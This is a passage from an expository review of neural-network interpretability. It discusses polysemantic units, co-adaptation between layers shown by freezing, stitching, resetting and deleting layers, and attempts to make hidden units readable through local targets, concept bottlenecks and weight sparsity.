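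The results also suggest that adding units isn't enough to stop individual units from responding to several unrelated things. Another AI model described each unit in words, then used the description to predict when the unit would be active. Guessing would be right half the time. In ordinary networks, the predictions were right 57% of the time with 256 units per layer and 67% with 8,192. In the network that allowed only eight active units, they were right 87% of the time. Even 8,192 units may be too few for everything the ordinary network represents, or units may mix features for some other reason.

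### Mixing when there is room for every feature

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that units can become polysemantic by chance, even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. The random initial weights make one unit respond slightly more to eyes than the others do. Training increases this difference, and if it also favours sparse activity, that unit becomes the only one that represents eyes. If the same unit also happened to start with the strongest response to wheels, it can end up representing both.

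With n features and m units, any two features have the same leading unit with probability 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so on average n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs collide by sharing a leading unit. If both features push the unit in the same direction, the next layer cannot separate them, and training removes one of them from the unit. If they push in opposite directions, the next layer can separate them with ReLU, and the collision can last. About half of the collisions should therefore last. For 256 features, this predicts about 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256 units and about four in a layer of 4,096. Simulations came close to these numbers.

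In those simulations, no training example contained two features at once, so a shared unit never caused an error. If eyes and wheels often appeared together, sharing a unit could cause errors, and training would tend to separate them. The calculation therefore doesn't reliably estimate how many polysemantic units a real image classifier has, but it does show that finding one doesn't prove the network has too few units.

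In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) compares hand-built and trained networks that are small enough to inspect completely. Each network receives a point with coordinates x and y between −3 and 3 and must classify it by the quarter of the plane it lies in. Bleher treats x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 and y < 0 as the elementary features. In the first hand-built network, each feature has its own first-layer unit. The second layer recognises a quarter by adding the outputs of the two units that define it and subtracting 1.25 times the outputs of the other two.

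The other hand-built network has only three first-layer units, which compute ReLU(x + y), ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(−x − y). Each unit stands for one quarter of the plane, and the network chooses the fourth, the lower right, when all three output 0. This often fails. For example, the point (2, −0.5) is in the lower right, but the first unit outputs 1.5, so the network places the point in the upper right.

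Bleher also trained a network of each size from random weights.

| Network | First-layer units | Units that mix x and y | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 4 | 0 | 100% |
| Trained | 4 | 2 | 99.7% |
| Hand-built | 3 | 3 | 86.6% |
| Trained | 3 | 1 | 99.9% |

The trained network with four first-layer units had enough units to represent all four elementary features separately, but two of its units still mixed both coordinates. A shortage of units therefore can't explain the mixing. The explanation by Lecomte and colleagues doesn't fit well either, because x > 0 and y > 0 are both true for a quarter of the points and the training error didn't reward sparse activity. Mixed units may simply have worked well enough. With only one trained network of each size, we can't tell how common this is.

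It is also debatable whether those units are polysemantic. A unit that computes x + y mixes two features if the features are the signs of x and y, but detects only one if the feature is which side of a diagonal line the point (x, y) is on. Bleher notes that rotating the axes by 45 degrees would reverse which hand-built network counts as monosemantic. Photographs have no agreed set of axes. Elhage and colleagues suggest calling something a feature if a large enough network would reliably give it its own unit, though they admit this is slightly circular. By that definition, lipstick and wild boars are two features only if larger networks separate them.

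Superposition and chance can both occur in the same network. Shi and colleagues report that researchers have not measured how much each contributes to polysemantic units in trained models, but they describe one result that points to a shortage of units. Kong and colleagues split units into sparser ones without adding nonzero weights. On logic tasks, this reduced polysemanticity and improved accuracy, most of all where units had the most features to represent.

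### What later layers have to undo

Superposition would make units hard to name even without layer entanglement, but it also makes the entanglement worse. If a layer has a dedicated wheel unit, the next layer needs only one weight to use it. In the three-feature example, the next layer needs two weights in the right proportion, −0.5 and 0.866, and a ReLU to remove the interference. If we turned all three feature directions by 120 degrees, the layer would hold the same information, but an unchanged next layer would respond to every eye as if it were a wheel and to every wheel as if it were a leaf. Joint training therefore has to match the way one layer combines features to the way the next layer separates them.

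This also complicates tests that switch units off. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, warn that a polysemantic unit confounds the causal pathways of all the concepts it encodes. In the three-feature layer, switching off unit 1 erases the reading for eyes and lowers the readings for wheels and leaves from 1 to 0.75. Someone who tested only whether the network still recognised eyes would conclude that unit 1 was an eye detector. Switching off unit 2 doesn't affect eyes, but a wheel and a leaf then both produce readings of 0.25 for wheel and 0.25 for leaf in the next layer.

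## Experiments that freeze, swap, reset or remove layers

If joint training matches each layer to its neighbours, changing one layer of a trained network should make the other layers less useful. Researchers have tested this in four main ways. How to interpret a loss of accuracy depends on how much of the network can adapt after the change.

| Change to a trained network | What can adapt afterwards | What a large loss of accuracy suggests |
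|---|---|---|
| Freeze the lower layers and restart the upper ones | All the upper layers | Training can't rebuild upper layers that suit the frozen ones |
| Join the lower half of one network to the upper half of another | One small layer between them | The halves differ by more than a simple change of coordinates |
| Reset a layer to its weights from before training | Nothing | The network relies on what that layer learned |
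| Delete layers or change their order | Nothing | Other layers rely on that layer's output, or on its position |

### Freezing the lower layers and retraining the rest

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues trained an eight-layer convolutional network on 500 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The network classified 62.5% of new photographs correctly. For each n from 1 to 7, they then froze its first n layers, gave the layers above new random weights, and trained those upper layers on the same 500 classes.

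With one or two frozen layers, the retrained network was as accurate as the original. It was less accurate with three, least accurate with four or five, and almost as accurate as the original with six or seven. When the copied layers were trained along with the rest, accuracy did not drop.

The loss in the middle is surprising because putting the original upper layers back on the frozen ones would have given 62.5% every time. The frozen layers therefore held all the information the network needed, but upper layers trained from a new random start didn't use it as well. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to fragile co-adaptation, meaning that units in neighbouring layers had adjusted to one another in a way that the upper layers couldn't relearn alone. Near the top of the network, only one or two layers have to be relearned, which is apparently easy enough.

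Because the task stayed the same, the loss could not have come from frozen layers being too specialised for a different task. To measure the effect of specialisation, Yosinski and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower layers from a network trained on the other 500 classes. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. With three to five frozen layers, most of the loss also appeared in the same-task runs, so they attributed it mainly to co-adaptation. With six or seven, the same-task loss nearly disappeared, and specialisation explained most of the remaining loss. With seven frozen layers, the loss was about 8 percentage points when the classes were divided at random, and 25 when one network had learned man-made objects and the other natural ones.

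This test detects dependence between layers only when retraining can't restore it. In the two-weight network, the right value of each weight depends completely on the other, but freezing w₁ at 2.77 does no harm because w₂ can still reach 2.16. So the result for layers 1 and 2 shows that new upper layers can learn to use them, not that the upper layers are independent of them. A drop in accuracy may partly reflect how hard it was to train deep networks in 2014, before batch normalization. Each run took nine and a half days, so there were only a few for each layer.

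In a later experiment, a network with frozen layers lost little accuracy. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained a newer network, a ResNet-18, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They then froze its first three and last three layers, about half the network, and trained the middle layers on the full dataset. The resulting accuracy was within 2% of that of a network trained normally. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the middle layers of this network could evidently adapt to fixed layers on both sides.

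### Joining two networks

Freezing the lower layers still lets the upper layers change completely. A stricter test keeps both halves fixed and allows only a small adjustment between them. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, joined the lower layers of several networks to the upper layers of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier with five convolutional layers. Without adjustment, the joined networks were wrong more than 99% of the time, even when both halves were trained on the same photographs.

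They then inserted one linear layer at the join and trained only that layer, which computes weighted sums of the first network's feature maps. AlexNet's own error rate was 43%. The table gives the joined networks' error rates according to what the lower half was trained on.

| Join after convolutional layer | ImageNet | ImageNet and photographs of places | Photographs of places only |
|---|---|---|---|
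| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Most of the original failure therefore came from a difference in coordinates. Similarly, the mismatched two-weight networks, which output 7.7 instead of 6, give the right answer when the signal between the layers is multiplied by 0.78. The errors that remain after layer 5 are harder to explain this way, especially for the network trained only on places, whose deeper layers seem to have learned different things.

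Bansal and colleagues call the added error the stitching penalty. When they joined two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the examples they saw, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points, whichever layer they chose for the join. It was at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labels and the other mostly without them. The joining layer combines feature maps at each position separately and can't compare neighbouring positions, so it has little capacity to learn the task by itself. To check this, they used an untrained network as the lower half, and the penalty was high, especially at later layers.

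The units of two networks that can be joined needn't match one to one, because the joining layer can mix units freely. An eye detector in one network might correspond to a combination of ten units in the other. The claim that the two layers hold similar information also needs more evidence. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a late layer of one small residual network could feed a much earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They suspect that the joining layer finds activations that differ from those the upper half normally receives but lead to similar answers. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully joined clustered random noise to networks trained on handwritten digits or ImageNet.

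Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a harder stitching test. They start with random noise and adjust it until the first network's hidden output is almost the same as for a real photograph. The second network may still respond very differently to the two images. They train the joining layer on the artificial images and then test the joined network on real ones. The score falls if the second network relies on details that barely affect the first network's hidden output. On this test, ordinary image classifiers and classifiers trained to withstand deliberately misleading images were less alike than earlier stitching results had suggested.

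A poor result can be misleading too. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined two large vision models with 24 layers each: DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which learned from images and text. When they joined the models after layer 2 and trained the joining layer only on the final task, the combined model classified 25.1% of test images correctly. When they first trained the joining layer to reproduce SigLIP2's final features, accuracy rose to 51.7%, although the frozen layers were the same. Training it to match the activations at the join worked less well, because small mismatches there could grow in later layers.

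In this experiment, accuracy was higher when the models were joined at later layers, reaching 71.8% after layer 22, whereas Lenc and Vedaldi had the most success joining them at early layers. Mai and colleagues suggest that the early layers of these newer models may be more specific to how each model was trained.

### Resetting layers to their starting weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) saved the random starting weights of every layer. After training, they reset one layer at a time to its starting weights and measured accuracy without retraining. In a network with three hidden layers that classifies handwritten digits, resetting the first layer greatly reduced accuracy, while resetting any other layer reduced it very little. But replacing any layer's weights with new random ones from the same distribution reduced accuracy to chance.

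So the network needed almost nothing that any one of its later layers had learned, but it did need that layer's particular random starting values, because the other layers had adapted to them. This makes such a layer hard to interpret, since changes in its weights during training may have little effect on the network's answers.

VGG networks, deep convolutional networks built as a plain chain of layers, showed a similar pattern, in which only the lower layers were sensitive to resetting. In residual networks, the sensitive layers were spread out, often where the size of the feature maps changes. Zhang and colleagues also trained residual networks in which most blocks, or groups of layers, kept their random starting weights throughout, and others with the same blocks removed before training. All figures below are error rates.

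| Network and photographs | Fully trained | One block reset after training, average | Blocks never trained | Blocks removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

Resetting one block of the deepest network hardly mattered. Resetting all of these blocks together after training did far more damage than leaving them untrained from the start, although the blocks had random weights in both cases. When the blocks were never trained, the other layers learned to work with their random weights, but in normal training they adapted to the trained blocks instead. This result is probably clearer evidence of co-adaptation than the freezing experiment, since it doesn't depend on whether a second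 round of training succeeds.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear relation between how much a layer's weights change during training and whether resetting the layer matters, and *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) reports the same. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) compares fifty ResNet-50 models trained on the same photographs and finds that different training methods make different layers critical, so the architecture alone doesn't determine a layer's importance.

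### Residual connections

In a plain network, each layer replaces the previous layer's output with its own. In a residual network, block i adds the result of its calculation, fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), to its input, yᵢ₋₁, and passes the sum, yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁), to the next block. The path that carries the input around the block is called a residual connection.

Suppose three blocks multiply their input by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. With residual connections, each block's result is added to its input, so an input of 1 becomes 1.1, then 1.32, then 1.452. Without the second block, the third receives 1.1 instead of 1.32, and the final output is 1.21, which is 17% too low. In a plain chain, the same blocks produce 0.1, 0.02 and 0.002. Without the second block, the third receives 0.1 instead of 0.02, and the final output is five times too large.

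*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) explains the difference by counting paths. The signal can pass through each block or go around it, so three blocks give eight paths. In the example, these contribute 1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.002, which sum to 1.452. Deleting the second block removes four paths but leaves the largest, whereas a plain chain has only the path worth 0.002, which runs through all three blocks.

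On CIFAR-10, deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to that of random guessing. In a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks, deleting a single block usually made no noticeable difference, though blocks that reduce the size of the feature maps mattered more. Deleting ten blocks raised the error rate to only about 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. Shuffling blocks also increased the error gradually.

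Residual connections also limit the choice of coordinates. Each block adds its output to its input, so both must use the same units in the same order. To reorder the units, we would have to make the same change in every block that contributes to the running sum, not only in the neighbouring layers. These shared coordinates help explain why a later block can use an earlier block's output without a joining layer.

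### Current language models

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as words or pieces of words and have residual connections around every layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Changes to the first layer were catastrophic, but after other changes the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next word. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

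Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to the language model Llama 2, mostly using its 32-layer version. Accuracy fell gradually when they skipped several middle layers, reversed their order or ran them in random order, and it fell more on mathematics than on commonsense questions. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre one reduced accuracy the most, even more than skipping them. The middle layers seem to represent information in a shared format but process it differently.

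In the three-block example, exchanging the first and second blocks leaves the output at 1.452, but replacing the second with a copy of the first lowers it to 1.331. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, made the same comparison in trained language models, measuring how much each change altered the model's predictions. Exchanging two layers was never more disruptive than replacing one with the other, and in the Pythia models the gap between the two effects grew during training. In Qwen3-8B, removing the layer chosen by the exchange test raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.5%. Removing a layer chosen because its activations resembled those of other layers raised it by 9.6%, so similar activations are a poor guide to whether a network can do without a layer.

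A loss of accuracy shows that a layer matters but not which other layers depend on it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this dependence in Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded what each layer added to the running sum, skipped one layer, and recorded the later additions again. They then divided the change in each later layer's addition by the addition's original size. The resulting score is 0 if the later layer doesn't depend on the skipped one, and 1 if the change is as large as the original addition.

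Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had much less effect on them. The second-half layers were still important for the model's next prediction, but they appear to make mostly separate corrections to the same answer. The main measurements used only ten mathematics problems, but *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights also make little use of their later layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in models trained on protein sequences, though some of those models also have early layers with little influence on later ones.

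How well a network tolerates swapped layers also depends on its architecture. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes models that run the same layers several times in a loop. Swapping blocks of two layers reduced accuracy much more in a fully looped model than in an ordinary one. Residual connections allow layers to depend only weakly on one another, but they don't guarantee it.

Dependence between layers is therefore measurable but uneven, and part of it disappears once a joining layer corrects for different coordinates. This dependence is also not enough to explain why single units are hard to name. The unit that responds to lipstick and wild boars belongs to a ResNet50, and networks of this type can often lose the learned weights of a whole block with only a modest rise in error. If strong dependence between layers were the main cause of hard-to-name units, we would expect fewer of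 them in residual networks than in plain ones, but none of these experiments tested that.

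## Experiments that give hidden layers their own training targets

If hidden outputs lack clear meanings because the training error has no term for them, adding one should change them. Researchers have tried this in several ways. Some give every layer the class labels and stop later layers from influencing earlier ones. This removes much of the entanglement between layers but doesn't require any unit to represent something people can name. Others keep joint training and add a penalty when units don't match object parts or named attributes, or force most connections between units to zero.

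### Class labels for every layer

*End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) compares joint and layer-wise training on the CIFAR-10 photographs. In the layer-wise version, each layer has a local classifier, a small extra network that turns the layer's output into ten class scores. The error in those scores adjusts only that layer and its classifier. To keep the error from reaching earlier layers, the computer passes their output upwards as usual but treats it as fixed when calculating gradients, which is called stopping the gradient. In residual networks, a whole block counts as one layer.

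In the network with one unit per layer, the joint-training gradient for the first weight, w₁, contained both later weights, w₂ and w₃. Suppose we instead attach a local classifier with a single weight, a, to the first hidden output, h₁. The local error is (ah₁ − t)², and the gradient for w₁ becomes 2(ah₁ − t) × a × f′(w₁x) × x. This gradient doesn't contain w₂ or w₃, so the first layer learns the same thing whatever the layers above it do. The second layer still has to adapt to the first, because it receives h₁ as its input.

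All the layers train at the same time, and only the last layer's classifier makes the network's final predictions. The table gives accuracy on test photographs when every classifier uses the same standard measure of error.

| Network | Joint training | Layer-wise, one-layer local classifiers | Layer-wise, two-layer local classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| ResNet18 | 93.9% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
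| ResNet50 | 94.7% | 89.9% | 90.4% |

Layer-wise training lowers accuracy more in the deeper networks. Moving from VGG11 to ResNet50 adds 3.2 percentage points under joint training, but only 0.6 or 2.0 under layer-wise training. Sakamoto and Sato also tried local targets that pull images of the same class together. With the best of these, the layer-wise ResNet50 reached 92.0% accuracy, while joint training with the same kind of target reached 96.3%.

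Linear probes on the two ResNet50s suggest why depth helps so little. The classes became gradually easier to separate from layer to layer in the jointly trained network, whereas in the layer-wise network they became much easier to separate in the early layers and then no easier. When Sakamoto and Sato jointly retrained the layers above that point in the layer-wise network, accuracy rose only from 89.9% to 90.8%, compared with 94.8% for the jointly trained network. They conclude that the early layers had already lost information that the later ones needed. The small gain doesn't prove this by itself, since Yosinski and colleagues found that new upper layers sometimes fail to use information that the frozen layers do contain.

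But a local target can destroy information, as a task with two-dimensional points shows. One class lies at a distance of 3 from the centre, mostly to the right, and the other at a distance of 1, mostly to the left. A network that computes the distance can separate them perfectly. But the first layer can only compute weighted sums, and its local classifier can only separate the classes with a straight line. Horizontal position is the most useful quantity for that classifier, so training with weight decay shrinks the vertical part of the layer's output to zero. The points (−0.5, 2.96) and (−0.5, 0.87) belong to different classes, but the first layer now gives the same output for both, so no later layer can tell them apart. In joint training, the error is measured after the later layers, which can compute the distance, so keeping the vertical coordinate can reduce the error.

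Sakamoto and Sato measured how strongly each layer's output depended on the photograph and on the label, using a statistic that also captures nonlinear dependence. In a jointly trained ResNet18, both kinds of dependence fell in the middle layers during training. Near the output, dependence on the label stayed high and dependence on the photograph fell slightly. In the layer-wise network, both fell in the middle layers and near the output. Sakamoto and Sato call the pattern in the jointly trained network layer-role differentiation, meaning that different layers develop different functions. They then rewarded every layer in layer-wise training for keeping information about the photograph. Dependence rose throughout the network, but accuracy fell and the layers still didn't develop different roles.

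A "role" here is a pattern of statistical dependence, which is very different from a function such as detecting eyes. Sakamoto and Sato didn't examine what single units respond to. Their local target also gives little reason to expect nameable units, because a linear classifier can work just as well using a mixture of ten units as using one. In early layers, the target may discourage detectors for parts that many classes share, such as eyes, because each layer has to separate all ten classes immediately.

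So training every layer on class labels makes classes separable in earlier layers but lowers accuracy. Other local targets could have different effects. The 2009 model that produced some of the best-known pictures of face parts also learned one layer at a time, but without class labels.

### Forward-forward training

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, trains a network layer by layer, and its original version uses no local classifiers. Each training input combines an image with a label, for example by marking the label in a corner of the image. Each layer learns to produce large activations when the label is correct and small ones when it is wrong. The layer rescales its output to a standard length before passing it on, so the next layer can't reuse the overall size of the activations and has to learn from other features of them. *Energy-Efficient Supervised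 Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, rather than a single deep network.

In principle, the rescaling should push layers towards different roles. Sakamoto and Sato tested this and found that accuracy fell as they added layers. A small convolutional network trained with the original algorithm classified only 9.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, no better than guessing, because the convolutional layers easily lost the label placed in the corner of the image. Supplying the label as an example image and mixing it in just before the layer being trained raised accuracy to 48.7%. *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also reports that earlier layers can be more useful than later ones for some classification tasks.

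Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, make a stronger claim about single units. They argue that a local training rule might produce monosemantic units in artificial networks, because animals' brains develop selective cells through local learning. Their method works on the output of CLIP, a large pretrained model that represents images and text. Each training example is the sum of the CLIP representations of two images. The pair is positive if both images come from the same broad category, such as dogs, and negative otherwise. Each layer has a "goodness" score, G = (h₁² + … + h_M²)/M, the average of its squared activations. Training raises G for positive pairs and lowers it for negative ones, and no gradient passes between layers.

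Tang and colleagues also divide the units into groups, one for each category, and send each image only to its own category's group. With ten categories, the method trains ten small networks side by side. A group that processes only images of dogs can't learn what separates dogs from trucks, and the researchers expect it to learn differences among dogs instead.

To score monosemanticity, the researchers found the 20 images that activated each unit most and kept the units whose images were most alike according to CLIP. A language model wrote a caption for each image, then one sentence describing what a unit's 20 images had in common. Two language models checked whether that description applied to each caption. Across 430 selected units, the descriptions applied to 82.9% of the images according to one model and 82.4% according to the other. First-layer units responded to concrete things such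 as eggnog. One second-layer unit responded to chains, knots, padlocks and necklaces, and one third-layer unit responded to scenes with water in the background.

These results don't show that local training produced the readable units. Tang and colleagues didn't train the same three layers with backpropagation and score them the same way for comparison. They also chose which units to score by how similar their top images were, which favours units whose top images share a theme. They scored only those top images, so a unit's score wouldn't drop if it also responded moderately to many unrelated things. CLIP's representations already place similar images close together, and dividing the units by category could make them more selective under any training method.

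The goodness score doesn't favour nameable units either. Like weight decay, it depends only on a sum of squares, so spreading a feature over two units can score as well as giving it its own unit.

Tang and colleagues compared the accuracy of their method with that of backpropagation, using networks trained from scratch instead of layers added to CLIP. Their method reached 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and backpropagation reached 87.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, they reached 49.9% and 65.9%. The gap almost disappeared on handwritten digits, at 98.4% and 98.8%. The researchers reported no monosemanticity scores for either set of networks, so we can't tell whether the less accurate ones had more readable units.

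### Filters that must find one part

In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) more directly penalised filters that didn't behave like part detectors, without telling the network where any part was. Their penalty assumes that a part detector's feature map should have a single compact peak for one category of object, because an object has only one head, and should be inactive for every other category.

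They express this with templates, grids of the same size as the feature map. Each position where the peak might be has its own template, whose value is highest at that position, falls to zero a quarter of the map's width away, and reaches its lowest value at half the width. One more template is negative everywhere and represents an image without the part. The training algorithm assigns each filter to the category that activates it most. The penalty is the negative of the mutual information between the filter's feature maps and the templates, so it is low when the feature map leaves little doubt about which template fits. A filter that responds to both the head and the legs of a cat matches no template well. The network also masks each feature map with the template centred on its strongest activation, which removes activity far from the peak.

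The penalty applies to filters in the top convolutional layers. The output error still trains the network jointly, and each of these filters receives one gradient from that error and another from its own penalty.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu tested the method on photographs in which people had outlined the parts of six kinds of animal. They counted a filter as finding a part in an image if the overlap between its active region and the outlined part covered more than 20% of their combined area. A filter's part score is the share of images in which it found its best-matching part. The table gives averages for networks that recognise one kind of animal at a time.

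| Network | Part score, ordinary | Part score, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 | 0.654 | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| VGG-M | 0.357 | 0.708 | 96.8% | 94.2% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 | 0.390 | 97.7% | 95.5% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 | 0.770 | 98.7% | 95.4% |

The part scores rose a lot, and accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. But when one network classified all six animals, accuracy improved. In VGG-16 it rose from 89.7% to 91.6%, while the part score rose from 0.723 to 0.897. Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggest that clearer filters early in training made the rest of the learning easier.

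Some of the gain in part scores may come from the mask. The researchers measured the active regions after masking, and a compact region is more likely to overlap well with a single part, whatever the filter has learned. The scores also don't show whether filters learned eyes or mouths. For example, the researchers merged a cat's head, eyes, ears and nose into one part called the head. A filter that responded only to a cat's eye would probably have failed the test, because an eye covers much less than 20% of a head.

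The templates also exclude some good part detectors. A unit that responds to both eyes of a cat has two peaks, so Zhang, Wu and Zhu expect the left and right eyes to need separate filters. A unit that responds to the eyes of cats, dogs and horses is excluded because it is active for too many categories. The penalty therefore produces one kind of part detector, which may not be the kind networks learn without it.

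Even so, this experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that joint training prevents readable units, because the same procedure trained both the ordinary VGG-16 and the more readable one, with an extra term in the error for the latter. The result fits better with the simpler explanation that ordinary training does nothing to favour filters that each respond to one part.

### Units with assigned names

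Zhang, Wu and Zhu let training determine which part each filter detected, whereas Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, chose in advance what each unit should represent. They gave one layer a unit for each named attribute, or concept, such as wing colour or beak shape. The later layers received only those units' outputs. Training reduced the sum E(task) + λ × E(concepts), where the second error measures how far each unit is from its attribute's correct value and λ sets how much that error counts.

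They compared this joint method with two others. In sequential training, the concept units learn first, and the final classifier then learns from their outputs. In independent training, the final classifier learns from the correct attributes instead. The table gives error rates on 11,788 bird photographs covering 200 species and 112 attributes.

| Training | Error on species | Average error on attributes |
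|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, using a linear probe |
| Joint, with concept error | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |

A linear probe on the ordinary network made three times as many attribute errors as the jointly trained concept units, so that network evidently didn't represent these attributes in a form the probe could read as accurately. Adding the concept error to joint training lowered species accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, much less than training the two halves separately did. On a second task, grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the concept networks were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one.

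A concept unit also allows a causal test. If the unit's value wrongly indicates a bone spur in an x-ray, a radiologist can correct it and see whether the grade changes. In simulations, Koh and colleagues found that correcting some units substantially improved accuracy.

### Leaking concept units

A unit can predict "black wings" accurately without detecting black wings, and the labels in the bird experiment make this likely. Individual annotations were noisy, so if most crows in the collection had black wings, Koh and colleagues labelled every crow as having them, even if a photograph hid them. A unit could then predict the label correctly by recognising a crow from its beak. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) checked which parts of the image influenced the units most, and found that accurate concept units didn't rely only on the relevant parts.

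This is partly a problem with the data. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that concept units can learn to use the right parts of the image if the concepts don't always occur together. If every bird with black wings also has a black beak, the training data doesn't distinguish the two.

Concept units can also carry information unrelated to their names, a problem called leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave an extreme example in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed all the 4s and 5s from a collection of handwritten digits, then trained one unit for "is a 4" and another for "is a 5", so the correct answer for both was always no. A second network had to decide from those two outputs alone whether each digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, whereas guessing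 would have been right about half the time.

The leak occurs because each unit gives a probability rather than a yes or no. A digit that looks slightly like a 4 gets a slightly higher value than one that looks nothing like it, and these small differences carry information about the digit's shape. Joint training can't have caused the leak, because the concept units had finished training before the odd-or-even task began.

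However, joint training can make leakage worse. In another experiment, each example had three independent yes-or-no properties, and the network had to predict whether at least two were true. It had concept units for only two of the properties, so when exactly one of those two was true, the answer depended on the third. Perfect information about those two properties alone gives a score of 0.875, where the score is the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. The jointly trained network scored 0.999, so the two units must also have carried information about the third property. Mahinpei and colleagues could partly predict that property from either unit alone.

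Leakage matters most for the causal sense of meaning. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a network that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its "young" unit. That unit might still predict well who is young, but the final classifier uses it for something else, so someone reading the classifier's weights would draw the wrong conclusion about the role of age.

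One remedy is to pass on only a yes or no for each concept. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared such "hard" networks with "soft" ones that pass on probabilities. Switching from soft to hard lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 67.3% on the bird photographs, from 69.6% to 68.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 39.3% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100. Park's own version also uses yes-or-no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together, so if a user confirms that a bird has a black crown, the network also raises its estimate for a black throat. This version reached 72.4% on the birds and 71.5% on CIFAR-10, and Park found no leakage in tests. Mahinpei and colleagues had been less optimistic about hard concepts, because even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no units can together capture a good deal about an image.

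Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, questions whether leakage is always a fault. A list of concepts is rarely complete. If it leaves out scales, a network that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognise reptiles, so accuracy suffers unless the missing information leaks through. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing some leakage while training the network to give good answers when a user sets all the concepts correctly, which keeps the units useful as controls. A user still can't reconstruct the whole decision from the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this, noting that an incomplete list never fully explains a decision, with or without leakage.

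So a concept target reliably gives a hidden unit a name and makes it respond as the name suggests, but it doesn't ensure that the unit carries no other information. The target also applies to only one layer, so the convolutional layers below the concept units in the bird network still had no targets of their own and could be as hard to interpret as before.

### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make units interpretable without specifying in advance what each should represent. They trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in 1,000. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations. The layers still learned jointly from the error at the output, but each unit had few connections,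 which discourages a network from spreading one concept over many units.

They tested the models on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still perform it when every other unit was fixed at its average value. They called this set, with the connections between its units, a circuit. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task, so the model depended on them.

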